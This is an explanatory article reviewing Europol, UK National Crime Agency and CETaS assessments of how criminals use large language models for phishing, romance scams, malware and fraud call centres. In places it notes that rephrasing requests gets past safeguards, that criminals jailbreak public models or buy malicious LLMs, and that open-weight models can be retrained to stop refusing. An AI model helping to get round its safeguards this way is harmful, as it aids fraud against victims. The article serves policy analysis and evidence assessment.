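# Europol and law enforcement assessments of criminal use of large language models

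## Europol's March 2023 report on ChatGPT

Since March 2023, police bodies and researchers who work with them have published a series of assessments of how criminals use large language models, mainly for fraud, deception and cybercrime. The first came from Europol, the European Union's agency for law enforcement cooperation. Europol has since published others, as have the UK's National Crime Agency and CETaS, a British research centre for technology and security. They all touch on three questions that need separate answers: what a model can do, what criminals actually do with it, and how much crime results.

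A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes text and computer code in response to requests. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known product built on one. LLMs are a type of generative AI, which also includes systems that produce images, audio and video. Europol's *ChatGPT*, a 14-page report dated 27 March 2023, explains for the general reader how OpenAI trained the model in two phases. The model first learned the patterns of language by predicting missing words in a vast body of text. OpenAI then trained it further using people's feedback on its answers.

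Developers also try to make their models refuse harmful requests through training and filters, known as safeguards. A jailbreak is a request worded so that those safeguards fail. One of ChatGPT's filters in early 2023 checked text for sexual, hateful or violent content and for the promotion of self-harm. Such a filter is poorly suited to detecting fraud. A message asking an accounts clerk to settle an invoice contains nothing hateful or violent, and whether it is a crime depends on who sends it and why.

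### Europol and its Innovation Lab

Europol is based in The Hague and has more than 900 staff, about 100 of them criminal analysts, according to the European Union's profile of the agency. Its officials cannot arrest suspects or conduct independent investigations, according to the Dutch government's website Netherlands and You. They help national police forces exchange information, analyse it for them and support their operations. The latest reform plan, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would make the agency a technology and innovation hub for those forces but leave coercive powers with the member states. The Commission also found that national forces contribute data unevenly, which leaves gaps in Europol's information and affects anything it publishes about crime levels.

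In October 2019, EU ministers gave their overall support to an innovation lab at Europol that would monitor new technology and develop common tools, and a number of them pressed for proper funding, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2019). The Council of the EU's *The future direction of EU internal security* (2019), a note that the Finnish presidency wrote for ministers the week before the meeting, explains the reasoning. Governments wanted police to anticipate the risks of developments such as 5G networks, AI, encryption and drones, and to make use of them. They also wanted to pool scarce money and expertise.

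The Innovation Lab that followed was small. In a progress report to its management board in September 2023, Europol (2023) counted sixteen team members. One of the Lab's three offices, the Observatory, does foresight work on emerging technology and had recently published on deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, audio or video of people) and the metaverse. In the ChatGPT report, the Lab did not try to provide a threat assessment, in which a police or intelligence body judges how serious a type of crime is and where it is heading.

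### The workshops

Public excitement about ChatGPT prompted the Lab to organise workshops with staff from across the agency, including operational analysts, IT staff, and specialists in organised crime, cybercrime and counterterrorism. Participants tested criminal uses of the model and looked at how it might help investigators. The Lab chose ChatGPT because it was the most prominent and most commonly used model open to the public, and hoped the exercise would help police understand the challenges that other generative models could pose.

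ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 during the workshops. In March 2023 OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4, to paying subscribers and claimed that it was less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content. Europol rechecked its cases on GPT-4 and reported that all of them still worked, and that some of the potentially harmful answers were more advanced than GPT-3.5's.

Europol's check showed that the upgrade to GPT-4 blocked none of the uses that the workshops had found. This can be true even if, as OpenAI claimed, GPT-4 answered a smaller share of harmful requests, because Europol was checking only whether each use was still possible. A model that refused nine wordings of a request but answered the tenth would still fail Europol's check, even if its predecessor had answered all ten.

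On safeguards in general, the participants concluded that users could get around many of them fairly easily by changing how they phrased a request.

Europol wrote two versions of the report, a short one for the public and a longer, more detailed one for law enforcement only. There is a clear reason not to publish working instructions for misuse, but as a result outsiders have the conclusions without the records they are based on.

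### Fraud, propaganda and code

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up money, information or access. Europol gave the fullest consideration to phishing, which is social engineering through messages that pretend to come from a trusted sender. Many mass-produced scams used to be recognisable by their bad spelling, bad grammar or vague content. Europol argued that ChatGPT would let someone with only basic English write a convincing message in the name of an organisation or a person. The same user could easily adapt the message for a fraudulent investment offer, business e-mail compromise (in which the criminal poses as a business contact to divert a payment) or CEO fraud (in which an employee receives an urgent order that seems to come from the head of the company).

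Besides writing grammatically, ChatGPT could respond to messages in context, which matters because many frauds depend on keeping the victim in a long conversation. It could also imitate the writing style of a particular person or group, and generate fake social media engagement to make a fraudulent investment offer look popular. Europol expected these capabilities to make online fraud faster to produce, more convincing and much larger in scale.

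Europol's claim about fluency is easy to accept, since writing correct English on request was among the things GPT-3.5 did best. The effect on victims is harder to judge. Europol assumed that people often recognise scams by their writing mistakes, but it gave no figure for how often, so the report can't be used to estimate how many more people would fall for a scam without them. Fraudsters also need things that better prose doesn't provide, such as a list of targets and a bank account to receive the money.

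Europol's examples for terrorism and propaganda are less detailed. ChatGPT could help a user gather information on matters such as terrorism financing or anonymous file sharing, and it could easily produce text supporting a chosen narrative, including views already debunked as disinformation. Europol added that some readers might trust such text more because they assume that a machine's writing is objective. It also listed child sexual abuse among the crimes that ChatGPT could facilitate, but gave no worked example. The Council presidency's summary of the findings for national governments that May, *Artificial intelligence from a law enforcement perspective* (Council of the EU, 2023), specified the online grooming of children.

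Europol also reported that ChatGPT could already produce basic malicious tools, such as fake web pages for phishing and harmful scripts that run inside office documents. It acknowledged that these tools were simple, but they mattered because people who could not program could now make them. GPT-4 was better at identifying what code was meant to do and at correcting errors, which made it even more useful to beginners. Skilled criminals could use it to refine or automate more advanced work.

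Europol then moved from possible use to actual use, writing that malicious actors had quickly exploited ChatGPT to create malware. Its example was a December 2022 blog post by Check Point Research, part of a cybersecurity company, in which the company's own researchers showed that ChatGPT could help with a whole attack, from the deceptive e-mail to remote control of the victim's computer. Like the workshops, this demonstration is evidence of what a model can do rather than of criminal use. Computer Weekly's *Europol warns cops to prep for malicious AI abuse*, which reported on the findings, noted that the security community then regarded the malware risk as a longer-term one.

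### The argument from public information

Europol conceded that everything ChatGPT could tell a criminal was already freely available on the internet, which raises the question of what ChatGPT changes for someone who could have found the same material with a search engine.

Europol argued that ChatGPT makes it "significantly easier" to understand a crime and then carry it out, because a user can ask questions in context and receive specific steps. It called this way of learning "explorative communication", in which a user asks simple questions on almost any subject and goes deeper with each one, without having to search for and summarise the material by hand. Europol gave the idea only a few sentences, but it deserves more because the case for worrying about novices depends on it.

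Someone without training who uses a search engine must first know that a method exists and roughly what it is called. They must then choose among pages written for other readers, some of them wrong or out of date, and work out how the pieces fit together and which ones apply to their own situation. They may give up at any of these points. A language model provides the same facts but assembles them for the user, who can start with a vague question, ask about anything they didn't understand in the answer, and have general advice turned into steps for their own case.

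If that work was keeping some people out of crime, a barrier to entry (the skill, money or contacts a person needs before they can commit a given crime) could have remained even though the information had been public for years. A model could lower that barrier without revealing any secrets, so the fact that the material is public does not refute Europol.

A bigger weakness in Europol's argument about newcomers to crime is that they are the people least able to notice a bad answer from ChatGPT. Europol itself warned that ChatGPT's answers were often basic, could sound very plausible and still be wrong, and came without references. An experienced fraudster would probably notice a bad answer. Europol described the limitation near the start of the report and made the argument several pages later, without connecting the two.

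Lack of knowledge is also only one of the barriers to committing crime. It may be the main one for someone writing a simple phishing message, but someone who has learned how money laundering works still needs accomplices, accounts and some reason for other criminals to trust them, which an explanation can't provide. Europol overlooks this difference when it concludes that it would become "easier than ever" to commit crimes with no prior knowledge. Researchers can measure how much more a model helps than a search engine does, and some have since tried.

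### Forecasts and recommendations

Europol expected the models to improve and the criminal uses to improve with them. Reuters' *Europol sounds alarm about criminal use of ChatGPT, sees grim outlook* (2023) quoted an announcement in which "grim outlook" referred to criminals' potential exploitation of language models in general. The report itself uses the phrase more narrowly, in its passage on malicious code, where Europol said the tools were still quite simple but that such tools would inevitably improve.

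Europol made two other forecasts. The first was that chatbots could be combined with systems that generate synthetic media, so that one program could write a message and produce a convincing deepfake to accompany it. The second concerned the "dark LLM", Europol's term for a language model offered to criminals without safeguards or trained on harmful data. Such a model might be hosted on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software, and Europol thought that dark LLMs "may become a key criminal business model of the future". The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because if safeguards obstruct criminals who are willing to pay, somebody has a motive to sell them a model without safeguards. But the forecast is tentative, and Europol attached no date or probability to any of its forecasts. Later readers can therefore check whether events moved in the expected direction, but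 not whether they moved as far or as fast as Europol expected. The agency returned to all three subjects in its threat assessments from 2024 onwards.

The report's five recommendations are mostly for police forces. Europol wanted greater awareness of the potential harm, so that people would find and close loopholes quickly. It asked agencies to understand how LLMs affect all the areas of crime they might touch, including those that aren't primarily digital. It said officers should learn to use the models and to judge the output for accuracy and bias. It also said police should engage with the technology sector, so that safety mechanisms remain a priority and keep improving. Lastly, it suggested that agencies might explore their own models trained on police data, provided that they protect confidential information and respect fundamental rights.

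Two of the five therefore concern police use of language models, in keeping with the role ministers had given the Lab, to find opportunities as well as dangers. The Lab did not recommend that forces record when a model played a part in an offence. The second recommendation, to understand the impact, comes closest, but it does not specify how. The recommendations reached governments. In its note of May 2023, the Council of the EU asked member states whether they needed a common strategy against the criminal abuse of general-purpose AI such as LLMs.

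### What the workshops could demonstrate

A workshop of this kind can prove that a model is able to do something, because one success is enough. If a specialist asks for a phishing message and gets a good one, the model can write phishing messages. That was useful for the Lab to know, since ChatGPT had been public for four months and police had little experience of it. Europol described its work as a first exploration whose cases were "by no means exhaustive". The findings about output are now dated. GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 have been superseded, and what they could write in March 2023 is a poor guide to what a criminal can do with a current model.

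Europol did not publish the number of trials, so readers cannot tell whether a case worked on the first request or the fortieth, or how often the model refused. The public version also does not explain who decided that an answer was good enough to be dangerous, or by what standard. Europol's main worry was people with no prior knowledge, but its testers were experts in crime and computing who knew what to ask for and could tell useful answers from useless ones. A cybercrime specialist's ability to get a working script from ChatGPT is weak evidence that a teenager who has never programmed can do the same.

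The comparison with search engines has a similar gap. "Significantly easier" compares two conditions, but the workshops, as Europol described them, examined only one. To test the claim, a researcher could give the same task to two groups of novices, one with only a search engine and the other with both a search engine and a language model, and compare how far each group got and how long it took. Such a study might well have supported Europol's claim. Without it, the size of the advantage rests on expert judgement, and readers cannot tell whether it is a small convenience or a large change in who is able to commit a crime.

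Europol did not estimate how much crime involved large language models, and it would have struggled to do so. It is hard to tell from a fluent phishing e-mail whether a person or a model wrote it, and Europol judged that the tools then available for detecting machine-written text had very low accuracy.

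## Europol's threat assessments from 2024 to 2026

The 2023 workshops showed what ChatGPT could produce when police specialists asked it for help with crimes. Europol's threat assessments start from police cases, so they provide evidence of what criminals actually do. The annual Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) covers cyber-attacks, online fraud and online child sexual exploitation. The EU Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment (EU-SOCTA) covers all types of organised crime and appears every four years, according to *EU-SOCTA 2025* (Riehle, 2025), an article in the European criminal law journal eucrim.

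The appendix to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), that year's IOCTA, gives the clearest account of the method. The core data is criminal intelligence, supplied mostly by national police and partner organisations, from major investigations that Europol's European Cybercrime Centre supported in 2025. Analysts add the knowledge of the Centre's own specialists, internal and external reports, and open sources. They then judge the threat against indicators that include how criminals organise themselves, what infrastructure they use and how they affect society. Europol describes the data as "primarily" qualitative.

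Evidence from investigations can confirm that a criminal use has occurred, which the workshops could not do. For example, investigators might find on a fraudster's seized laptop that he used a chatbot to write to his victims. Such evidence is much less useful for estimating how common that use is. Europol supports large cross-border cases, which are not a random sample of crime, and an investigator may have no reason to record which software wrote a message. Police also look harder for some crimes than for others. In *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks*, published in June 2026, Europol acknowledged that the vast majority of the listed networks operating online were newly reported. It said this could reflect a greater threat, more attention from national authorities, or both.

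### From unfiltered models to stolen data, 2024 and 2025

Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2024*, published in July 2024, covered 2023 (Riehle, *IOCTA 2024*, 2024), the first full year in which ChatGPT was public. It used the term "malicious LLM" for what Europol had called a "dark LLM" the year before. Europol reported that such models were becoming prominent in crime-as-a-service, the trade in which criminals sell tools and services to other criminals. Services on the dark web could already help fraudsters write scripts and phishing e-mails. Sex offenders were using language models in extortion cases, where the models could help them refine how they groomed victims.

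So within sixteen months Europol had moved from a tentative forecast to an observation. Other passages in the same edition still described possibilities. Europol wrote that LLMs could easily generate convincing fraud e-mails, as the workshops had found. It thought that leaked ransomware code and better AI tools were "likely" speeding up the development of new variants, and that LLMs "might" let sex offenders groom children in any language. It did not say how many malicious LLMs were on sale or how many people had bought one. An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but not that the product works or that anyone has used it to commit a crime.

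Europol's language became firmer in the *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), published that March. In July 2024 it had written that AI tools "will lower the entry barrier to cybercrime". It now wrote that generative AI models had "drastically reduced the barriers to entry for digital crimes". It said criminals could write messages in several languages, target victims precisely across the world and create sophisticated malware, whereas the 2023 workshops had found only basic tools. It also said automation let criminals reach more victims with fewer resources. Europol says it drew on thousands of investigations, so cases may well support the firmer claim, but the chapter on AI contains no case or figure that would let a reader check it.

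The next IOCTA, in mid-2025, was about stolen data. eucrim's *IOCTA 2025* summarises it as an account of which data criminals want, how they get it and where they trade it. Europol said that language models make social engineering more effective, a point heise online's *Europol* also reported. To write a message tailored to one person, a model needs details such as the name of that person's bank or employer, which stolen data supplies. Europol had also said in the EU-SOCTA that criminals may exploit the same data several times over a number of years. A fraudster who returns to the same victim needs a new story each time, which a language model can write with little effort.

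### What Europol reported in 2026

Europol published IOCTA 2026 on 28 April (Riehle, 2026, *IOCTA 2026*). It covers criminals' use of language models more extensively than earlier editions did, and most of that coverage concerns fraud. Police reporting during 2025 suggested to Europol that online fraud, already notable for its volume and variety, had also become notable for its speed and for how well the perpetrators hid. Generative AI was helping networks outside the EU tailor their stories to people inside it. Europol's examples were criminals posing as bank helpdesk staff or police officers, and more realistic versions of business e-mail compromise and CEO fraud.

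Networks that run call centres use AI to write conversation scripts for their operators, and fraud networks also use it for help with coding. They increasingly use voice bots, which speak to potential victims first and pass the promising ones to a human operator. This could save a lot of staff time because most people who get such a call will not fall for it. For example, if a call centre rings 1,000 people for three minutes each and 20 show interest, using a bot for these opening calls would save the staff 50 hours. They would still spend 10 hours on the 20 interested people, at half an hour each.

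Europol also reported that ransomware groups were adding AI features to their services to attract affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware from its developers for a share of each ransom. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays, although gangs now rely more on threatening to publish data they have copied. Europol observed more than 120 ransomware brands in 2025. AI tools that assemble code, together with leaked source code from older gangs, made it easier to launch a new brand. Europol did not say which groups offered AI features or what the features did, but it described a service from a group called DragonForce that analyses stolen files and prepares call scripts and letters to put pressure on the victim. Europol did not say whether this service uses a language model, although one could do much of the work.

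Europol says the dark web "remains an important hub" for malicious LLMs. Their makers can tailor a model to a particular crime by feeding it material such as malware samples or guides to committing fraud, to make its answers more accurate.

Europol gave no figures for any of this, although it did for other tools, such as SIM boxes, which hold hundreds of phone cards and let fraudsters make calls and send texts in bulk without revealing who they are. For one Latvian group that rented out these boxes, it listed at least 1,200 devices, 40,000 SIM cards and more than 49 million online accounts created with them. Only one of the police operations that Europol presented as case studies involved AI, and it concerned a subscription service for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In discussing phishing and the takeover of victims' accounts, Europol named better telecommunications equipment,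 rather than AI, as the main change in how fraudsters operate.

### The "velocity gap"

Europol introduced IOCTA 2026 by warning of a widening "velocity gap" between criminals and police. AI tools let criminals prepare attacks faster, launch more of them, and tailor each one more closely to its victim. Criminals can also increasingly commit offences without taking part directly. Police must identify suspects and collect evidence under rules that were not designed for this pace.

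Much of the delay in police work has little to do with AI. Telecoms and internet companies have often deleted data by the time investigators ask for it, criminals use encrypted messaging services, and requests to another country's courts take time. Europol's passage on fake websites shows how these delays help fraudsters. A fraudster registers a web address, puts up an imitation of a bank's login page and starts collecting passwords. Police may need a slow cross-border procedure to have the site blocked, because there is no automated way to report it. A language model might save the fraudster a few hours in writing the page, but the delay in blocking it would exist without one.

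The gap can still widen if criminals speed up while police stay as slow as before, but whether it has widened, and by how much, is Europol's judgement. The agency could test this by recording each year how long fake sites take to claim their first victim and how long police take to get them blocked, but it published no such times. It recommends that police adopt AI, work more closely with private companies, and obtain longer data retention and better lawful access to data. Only the first recommendation is specific to AI. Europol has an institutional interest in wider powers and more resources, which is a reason to want these measurements but not a reason to think the warning is false.

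### The case for faster networks with fewer staff

Europol's position is strongest for criminals who are already operating, as a case from the June 2026 networks report shows. A criminal network ran several call centres in Albania that sold fake investments. It had about 450 employees, organised into teams under team leaders and managers. Employees often spoke to victims in the victims' own languages, and victims lost at least €50 million. Europol also reported that criminals had set up recruitment hubs in some EU countries, particularly to find call centre staff fluent in EU languages.

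To defraud people in Finland, a fraud network like this needs Finnish speakers who are willing to work for criminals, and each new employee might talk to the police. A model that writes the Finnish script, or a bot that handles the opening call, reduces this need. Unlike the newcomers Europol worried about in 2023, the network already has the fake trading platform, the lists of targets, the means to launder the money and the experience to reject a bad script.

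This version of the argument assumes only that criminal businesses get the same help with writing, coding and sorting customers that lawful businesses get, and it would be surprising if they did not. It does not depend on new kinds of crime, models made specially for criminals, or technology that works without supervision.

How much extra crime follows is harder to estimate, because faster writing helps a network only to the extent that writing was limiting it. If the limit is phone numbers or bank accounts, the network will still run out of them, however good its scripts are. Europol wrote in IOCTA 2026 that fraud networks can rebuild indefinitely as long as they can buy and register SIM cards in bulk. The Albanian case also suggests that writing isn't the only limit. That network, which police broke up in 2026 after a two-year investigation, still needed hundreds of people. It may have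 used AI, but Europol's account does not mention any.

Europol's membership figures also cannot show whether AI is replacing staff. The 821 networks on its 2024 list had almost 80,000 members in total, and the 731 on the 2026 list had more than 400,000. Europol attributed the increase mainly to a few very large networks in cyber-attacks and online fraud. Changes in which networks are listed could easily hide any reduction in staff due to AI.

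The networks report also repeats the claim that AI lowers barriers to entry for newcomers by making tools for text, images, video and automation widely available. The passage closely follows the wording of the 2025 EU-SOCTA, so it should not count as separate confirmation. Europol reports that 85% of the listed networks use legal businesses and 6% exploit young people, but its passage on AI gives no comparable share.

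### Agentic AI: developing or already here?

Agentic AI plans and carries out a series of actions with little human direction. A chatbot can draft a phishing message when a fraudster asks for one, whereas an agent could in principle find targets, write to them, answer replies and adjust its approach without further instructions.

IOCTA 2026 contains two different accounts of how far criminals have got with agentic AI. In the chapter on fraud, Europol wrote that its deployment "remains a developing driver for crime", and contrasted it with generative AI, which criminal networks already use effectively. In the closing chapter, Europol wrote that cybercriminals "have already begun leveraging" agentic systems that can conduct entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement.

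The two passages can be reconciled, with some effort. The first is about fraud and the second about cybercrime in general, so hackers may have started using agents before fraudsters. The second also says only that the systems are *capable* of conducting a whole workflow. A criminal might use such a system to scan for weak passwords and do the rest himself. On that reading, a few criminals have started using agents, but nobody has shown an agent committing a crime from start to finish.

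Europol gave no case or reference to show that autonomous crime has arrived, though most readers will take the second passage to mean that it has. It also introduced the chapter as a set of examples of what the future of cybercrime might look like, so a finding about the present would be out of place there. Riehle, summarising the assessment for eucrim, treated the subject as a forecast and wrote that autonomous systems "are expected to" automate parts of the criminal process. That is the safer reading of what Europol established. Evidence on whether criminals have in fact gone further has to come from outside Europol, and some of it comes from the companies that make the models.

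### Who supplied the evidence on malicious LLMs

For its statement about malicious LLMs on the dark web, Europol cited a November 2025 article by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, rather than a police investigation. It also cited "industry intelligence" for its statement that criminals frequently rely on public models they have jailbroken.

Security companies are a reasonable source because they watch criminal forums and see attacks on thousands of customers, including many attacks that are never reported to the police. But they also sell protection against the threats they describe, and they choose which findings to publish. The larger problem is double counting, because someone who reads a company's warning about malicious LLMs and then the same warning from Europol may conclude that police have confirmed it. Nothing in IOCTA 2026 shows that they have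 confirmed these two points. Europol may have intelligence that it can't publish, but readers can't tell whether it does.

The trade in malicious LLMs matters less if criminals can often get what they want by jailbreaking an ordinary public model, because they then have less reason to pay for a special one. Europol called criminals' reliance on public models a vulnerability without explaining why. The likely reason is that a company running a public model can see how people use it, close accounts and answer police requests, whereas nobody has that control over a model on a criminal's own server. If so, safeguards and monitoring at the large AI companies would help limit crime, even though some criminals get round them.

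The table sets the forecasts of March 2023 beside IOCTA 2026. Agentic AI has no row because it was not among them.

| Forecast in March 2023 | What Europol reported in 2026 | Basis Europol gave |
|---|---|---|
| Online fraud will become faster, more convincing and much larger in scale | Generative AI helps networks personalise fraud and target people in the EU at high speed and vast scale | Police reporting from 2025, with no estimate of AI's share |
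| Simple malicious coding tools will improve | Fraud networks get coding help from AI, AI tools help assemble ransomware, and ransomware services add AI features | No specific case or source |
| One program may combine a chatbot with synthetic media such as deepfakes | Voice bots screen victims before a human takes over; no example of one program producing both a message and a matching deepfake | No specific case or source |
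| Dark LLMs may become a key criminal business model | The dark web is an important hub for malicious LLMs, but criminals frequently use jailbroken public models | A security company and "industry intelligence", with no sales figures |

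## UK assessments by CETaS and the National Crime Agency

British bodies have tried to fill two gaps in Europol's assessments. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the UK's work against serious and organised crime, states how probable it thinks many of its judgements are. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how much language models help with fraud. In March 2025 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) recommended more of both. CETaS is a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

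### The CETaS report

CETaS published *AI and Serious Online Crime* on 31 March 2025. Joe Burton, professor of international security at Lancaster University, led a team of four authors that included Ardi Janjeva of the Alan Turing Institute. They spent four months on the research, interviewing and consulting people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. They concluded that criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage, but found widespread evidence of a "substantial acceleration", particularly in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse material.

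Interviews are a good way to find out what investigators are seeing, including in cases that have not reached court, but they are less good for measuring acceleration in criminal use of AI. A fraud officer who started looking for signs of AI last year will probably find more of them this year, even if criminals have not changed their habits.

Burton and his co-authors argued that AI helps criminals automate their work, reach many more victims, improve existing types of online crime and exploit people's psychological vulnerabilities. How much each of these matters depends on the crime. In child sexual abuse, image models produce the illegal material itself. In financial crime, a deepfake video of a company executive can persuade an employee to make a payment. Phishing depends on volume because most people ignore any given message.

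Romance scams are the clearest example of how language models can help criminals. A romance fraudster spends weeks or months pretending to love someone before asking for money. Each victim expects frequent, affectionate replies that show the fraudster remembers earlier conversations, which limits how many victims one fraudster can handle. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of a workshop that CETaS co-ran in March 2025, describes criminals using multilingual chatbots to manage several victims at once. CETaS research on romance fraud, summarised in Decision Marketing's *Love hurts*, also found that AI helps fraudsters invent more convincing personas and refine their manipulation of victims. A chatbot can answer at any hour and adjust its tone to someone who is lonely or recently bereaved, so the fraudster can spend much less time on each conversation.

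The CETaS team was also worried about open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025) reported the team's concern that criminals were using new Chinese open-weight models, with fewer safeguards, for more advanced tasks. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot withdraw that copy.

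### The recommendations and what followed

CETaS said UK law enforcement was "not adequately equipped" to deal with AI-enabled crime, the technology news site The Stack reported. CETaS mainly recommended a Home Office-funded AI Crime Taskforce within the NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit. The taskforce would gather data from police forces, identify the bottlenecks that still kept criminals from adopting AI, and keep a central database in which police would systematically log the AI tools that criminals misused. CETaS also wanted the NCA to produce regular intelligence assessments of criminal AI use, the AI Security Institute to make fraud an immediate priority in its misuse tests, and Europol to set up a working group on AI-enabled crime.

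The log may be the most useful of these proposals. Europol's 2023 recommendations included nothing similar. Even an incomplete log would let analysts compare one year with the next and see which models criminals use. It would be biased, because police would record AI only where they looked for it and recognised it. Forces could reduce this bias by asking the same questions in every fraud case.

The NCA said it would "closely examine" the recommendations, as Connor Jones reported for The Register. There is no public sign that the government has created the taskforce. The nearest equivalent is the Online Crime Centre, for which the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) provides £31 million. The Home Office and the NCA lead the centre, which was due to start work in April 2026 and brings together police, intelligence agencies, banks, and telecoms and technology companies. It covers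 fraud and high-volume cybercrime, whether or not AI is involved. Under the strategy, the centre will share data on the websites, e-mail addresses and phone numbers that criminals abuse, so that its members can block calls, freeze accounts and take down sites. That may prevent more fraud than an AI taskforce would, since the same measures also work against scams written by people. But the strategy does not list keeping a record of AI tools among the centre's functions.

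The NCA wrote an intelligence assessment titled *Update on the Threat from Generative AI Enabled Fraud* in 2025. It has not published the paper, but lists it as a source for its March 2026 fraud assessment. The title suggests that the NCA had assessed the subject before, so CETaS may not have influenced the paper.

The government has done less about open-weight models. When an MP asked in November 2025 about crimes linked to open-source AI, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones pointed to online services' duties to deal with illegal content and to measures against sexually explicit deepfakes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime* (2025). Neither would stop a fraudster running an altered language model on his own computer.

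### How the NCA expresses probability

The NCA uses the probability yardstick, a standard British scale that ties certain phrases to numerical ranges. "Almost certain" means 95 to 100%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, "likely" 55 to 75%, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, "unlikely" 25 to 35%, "highly unlikely" 10 to 20% and "remote chance" 0 to 5%. Europol's 2023 statement that dark LLMs "may" become a key criminal business model could correspond to almost any of these ranges.

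The National Assessment Centre (2026), the NCA's intelligence assessment unit, made the most specific British judgement about language models in a fraud assessment published on 9 March 2026 to inform the Fraud Strategy. The assessment drew on public sources and the centre's own intelligence. The centre judged it highly likely that LLMs, combined with phishing kits, are helping to make phishing significantly more common and more sophisticated. A phishing kit is a ready-made package for stealing information, typically with a copy of a bank's login page and a way of collecting what victims type into it. Criminals who use a kit don't need the technical skill to build the page themselves, and they can use an LLM to write the messages that bring people to it.

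The 80 to 90% range for "highly likely" describes the centre's confidence in that whole statement, not the share of phishing messages that involve an LLM or the share of the growth that LLMs caused. The centre did not define "significant", so the judgement could be correct whether LLMs account for a tenth of the growth or most of it. It cited the unpublished 2025 paper, so outsiders can't examine the evidence.

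Numerical probabilities make it possible to check forecasters' accuracy over time. If an agency makes 100 judgements that it calls highly likely, between 80 and 90 of them should prove true. But checking them requires finding out what happened, which is easier for an election or a coup than for the causes of growth in phishing. Unless researchers measure how much phishing text comes from models, nobody will be able to tell whether this judgement was right.

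The wording also changed in the Home Office strategy, which states that criminals use phishing kits and LLMs to write convincing messages and increase the volume of attacks, without saying how likely this is. The centre judged it highly likely that criminals adapt their use of generative AI to the victim and type of fraud, but the strategy says "likely". These small changes remove some of the precision that the scale was meant to provide.

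### Old crimes and new criminals

The National Crime Agency's view of how far criminals had adopted AI changed within about a year. Its *National Strategic Assessment 2025 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2025), based mostly on intelligence up to October 2024, reported that serious and organised criminals had not yet widely adopted generative AI and that, for the time being, the technology amplified existing risks rather than creating new ones. CETaS's findings were similar.

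The next annual assessment, the National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026), no longer said that adoption was limited. The NCA reported that AI translation and better scripts were helping fraudsters reach more victims and making fraud harder to recognise, and that automated e-mails tailored to each recipient were helping them get past filters. AI-generated malware was showing only "incremental improvements". The NCA also said that AI tools and LLMs "are lowering barriers to entry" by giving people with limited technical expertise the capability or tools to offend.

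About a week earlier, the fraud assessment had repeated the older view that criminals were using generative AI to enhance existing threats rather than to create entirely new ones. The National Assessment Centre produced both documents, so it would be odd for them to contradict each other.

The two statements are compatible because one is about types of crime and the other is about who commits them. For example, a chatbot could help a teenager who has never committed a crime send a phishing e-mail, which is an established type of crime. The fraud assessment also judged it highly likely that a growing variety of products had opened fraud to more criminals, including those with less experience or skill.

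The two assessments explain the falling barriers differently. The products in the fraud assessment are stolen data, kits for generating identity documents, phishing kits, software that disguises a caller's number, and tutorials. Most of these can work without a language model. The centre cited Europol's 2025 EU-SOCTA on how sellers of such products lower the barrier for beginners, so the British and European findings are not fully independent of each other. In the strategic assessment, the NCA gave AI tools and LLMs themselves as a reason barriers were falling.

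Neither of the two statements carries a probability, as the table shows.

| Judgement | Where the NCA made it | Term used | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals will increasingly adopt generative AI for fraud | Fraud assessment, March 2026 | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| LLMs, used with phishing kits, are helping phishing to grow significantly | Fraud assessment, March 2026 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
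| Criminal service providers will increasingly let low-skilled offenders use advanced technologies such as AI | Strategic assessment 2026 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| AI and automation are increasing the speed and volume of serious and organised crime | Strategic assessment 2025 | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI tools and LLMs are lowering barriers to entry | Strategic assessment 2026 | None | Not stated |
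| Generative AI enhances existing threats rather than creating entirely new ones | Fraud assessment, March 2026 | None | Not stated |

The NCA says it uses the scale because it can't always be certain of a development. A statement without a term from the scale could therefore be one the agency regards as fact, or one whose probability nobody assessed. This matters most for the claim about barriers to entry, which doesn't fit well with other findings in the same document. The NCA found that the overall capabilities of cybercriminals did not increase in 2025, and it saw no evidence of a substantial change in the fraud threat. The harm from both crimes rose, but the rise for cybercrime was due to a small number of very damaging attacks. The NCA also noted that being native speakers helped cybercriminals from English-speaking countries deceive people into giving them access. LLMs ought to be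 reducing that advantage, at least in writing.

Barriers could still be falling. Few people may have taken the opportunity yet, or better fraud prevention may have offset the effect of those who did. Many incompetent newcomers would also add little to overall capability. But the NCA has not published a count of first-time offenders, or of offenders who needed a model to commit their crime, and without one the claim that barriers are falling is only plausible. There is better evidence that AI makes people who already commit fraud more effective.

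The NCA's five-year forecast in the table suggests how the two explanations could merge. Someone who buys a phishing service may never write a prompt, because the seller has already built a model into the service. The buyer then needs only enough money and a seller he can trust. If most beginners come to use AI this way, police would do more good by pursuing the sellers than by worrying about chatbots' answers to novices.

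Graeme Biggar, the NCA's director general, put the agency's broader message more strongly in a speech at the launch, saying that technology was no longer merely enabling crime but driving it (National Crime Agency, *NCA launches the National Strategic Assessment 2026*, 2026). The assessment says that technological change is "almost certainly" reshaping serious and organised crime. That judgement covers social media, encrypted messaging, drones and many other technologies as well as AI, so it would be a mistake to apply the same confidence to language models.

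### The AI Security Institute's tests

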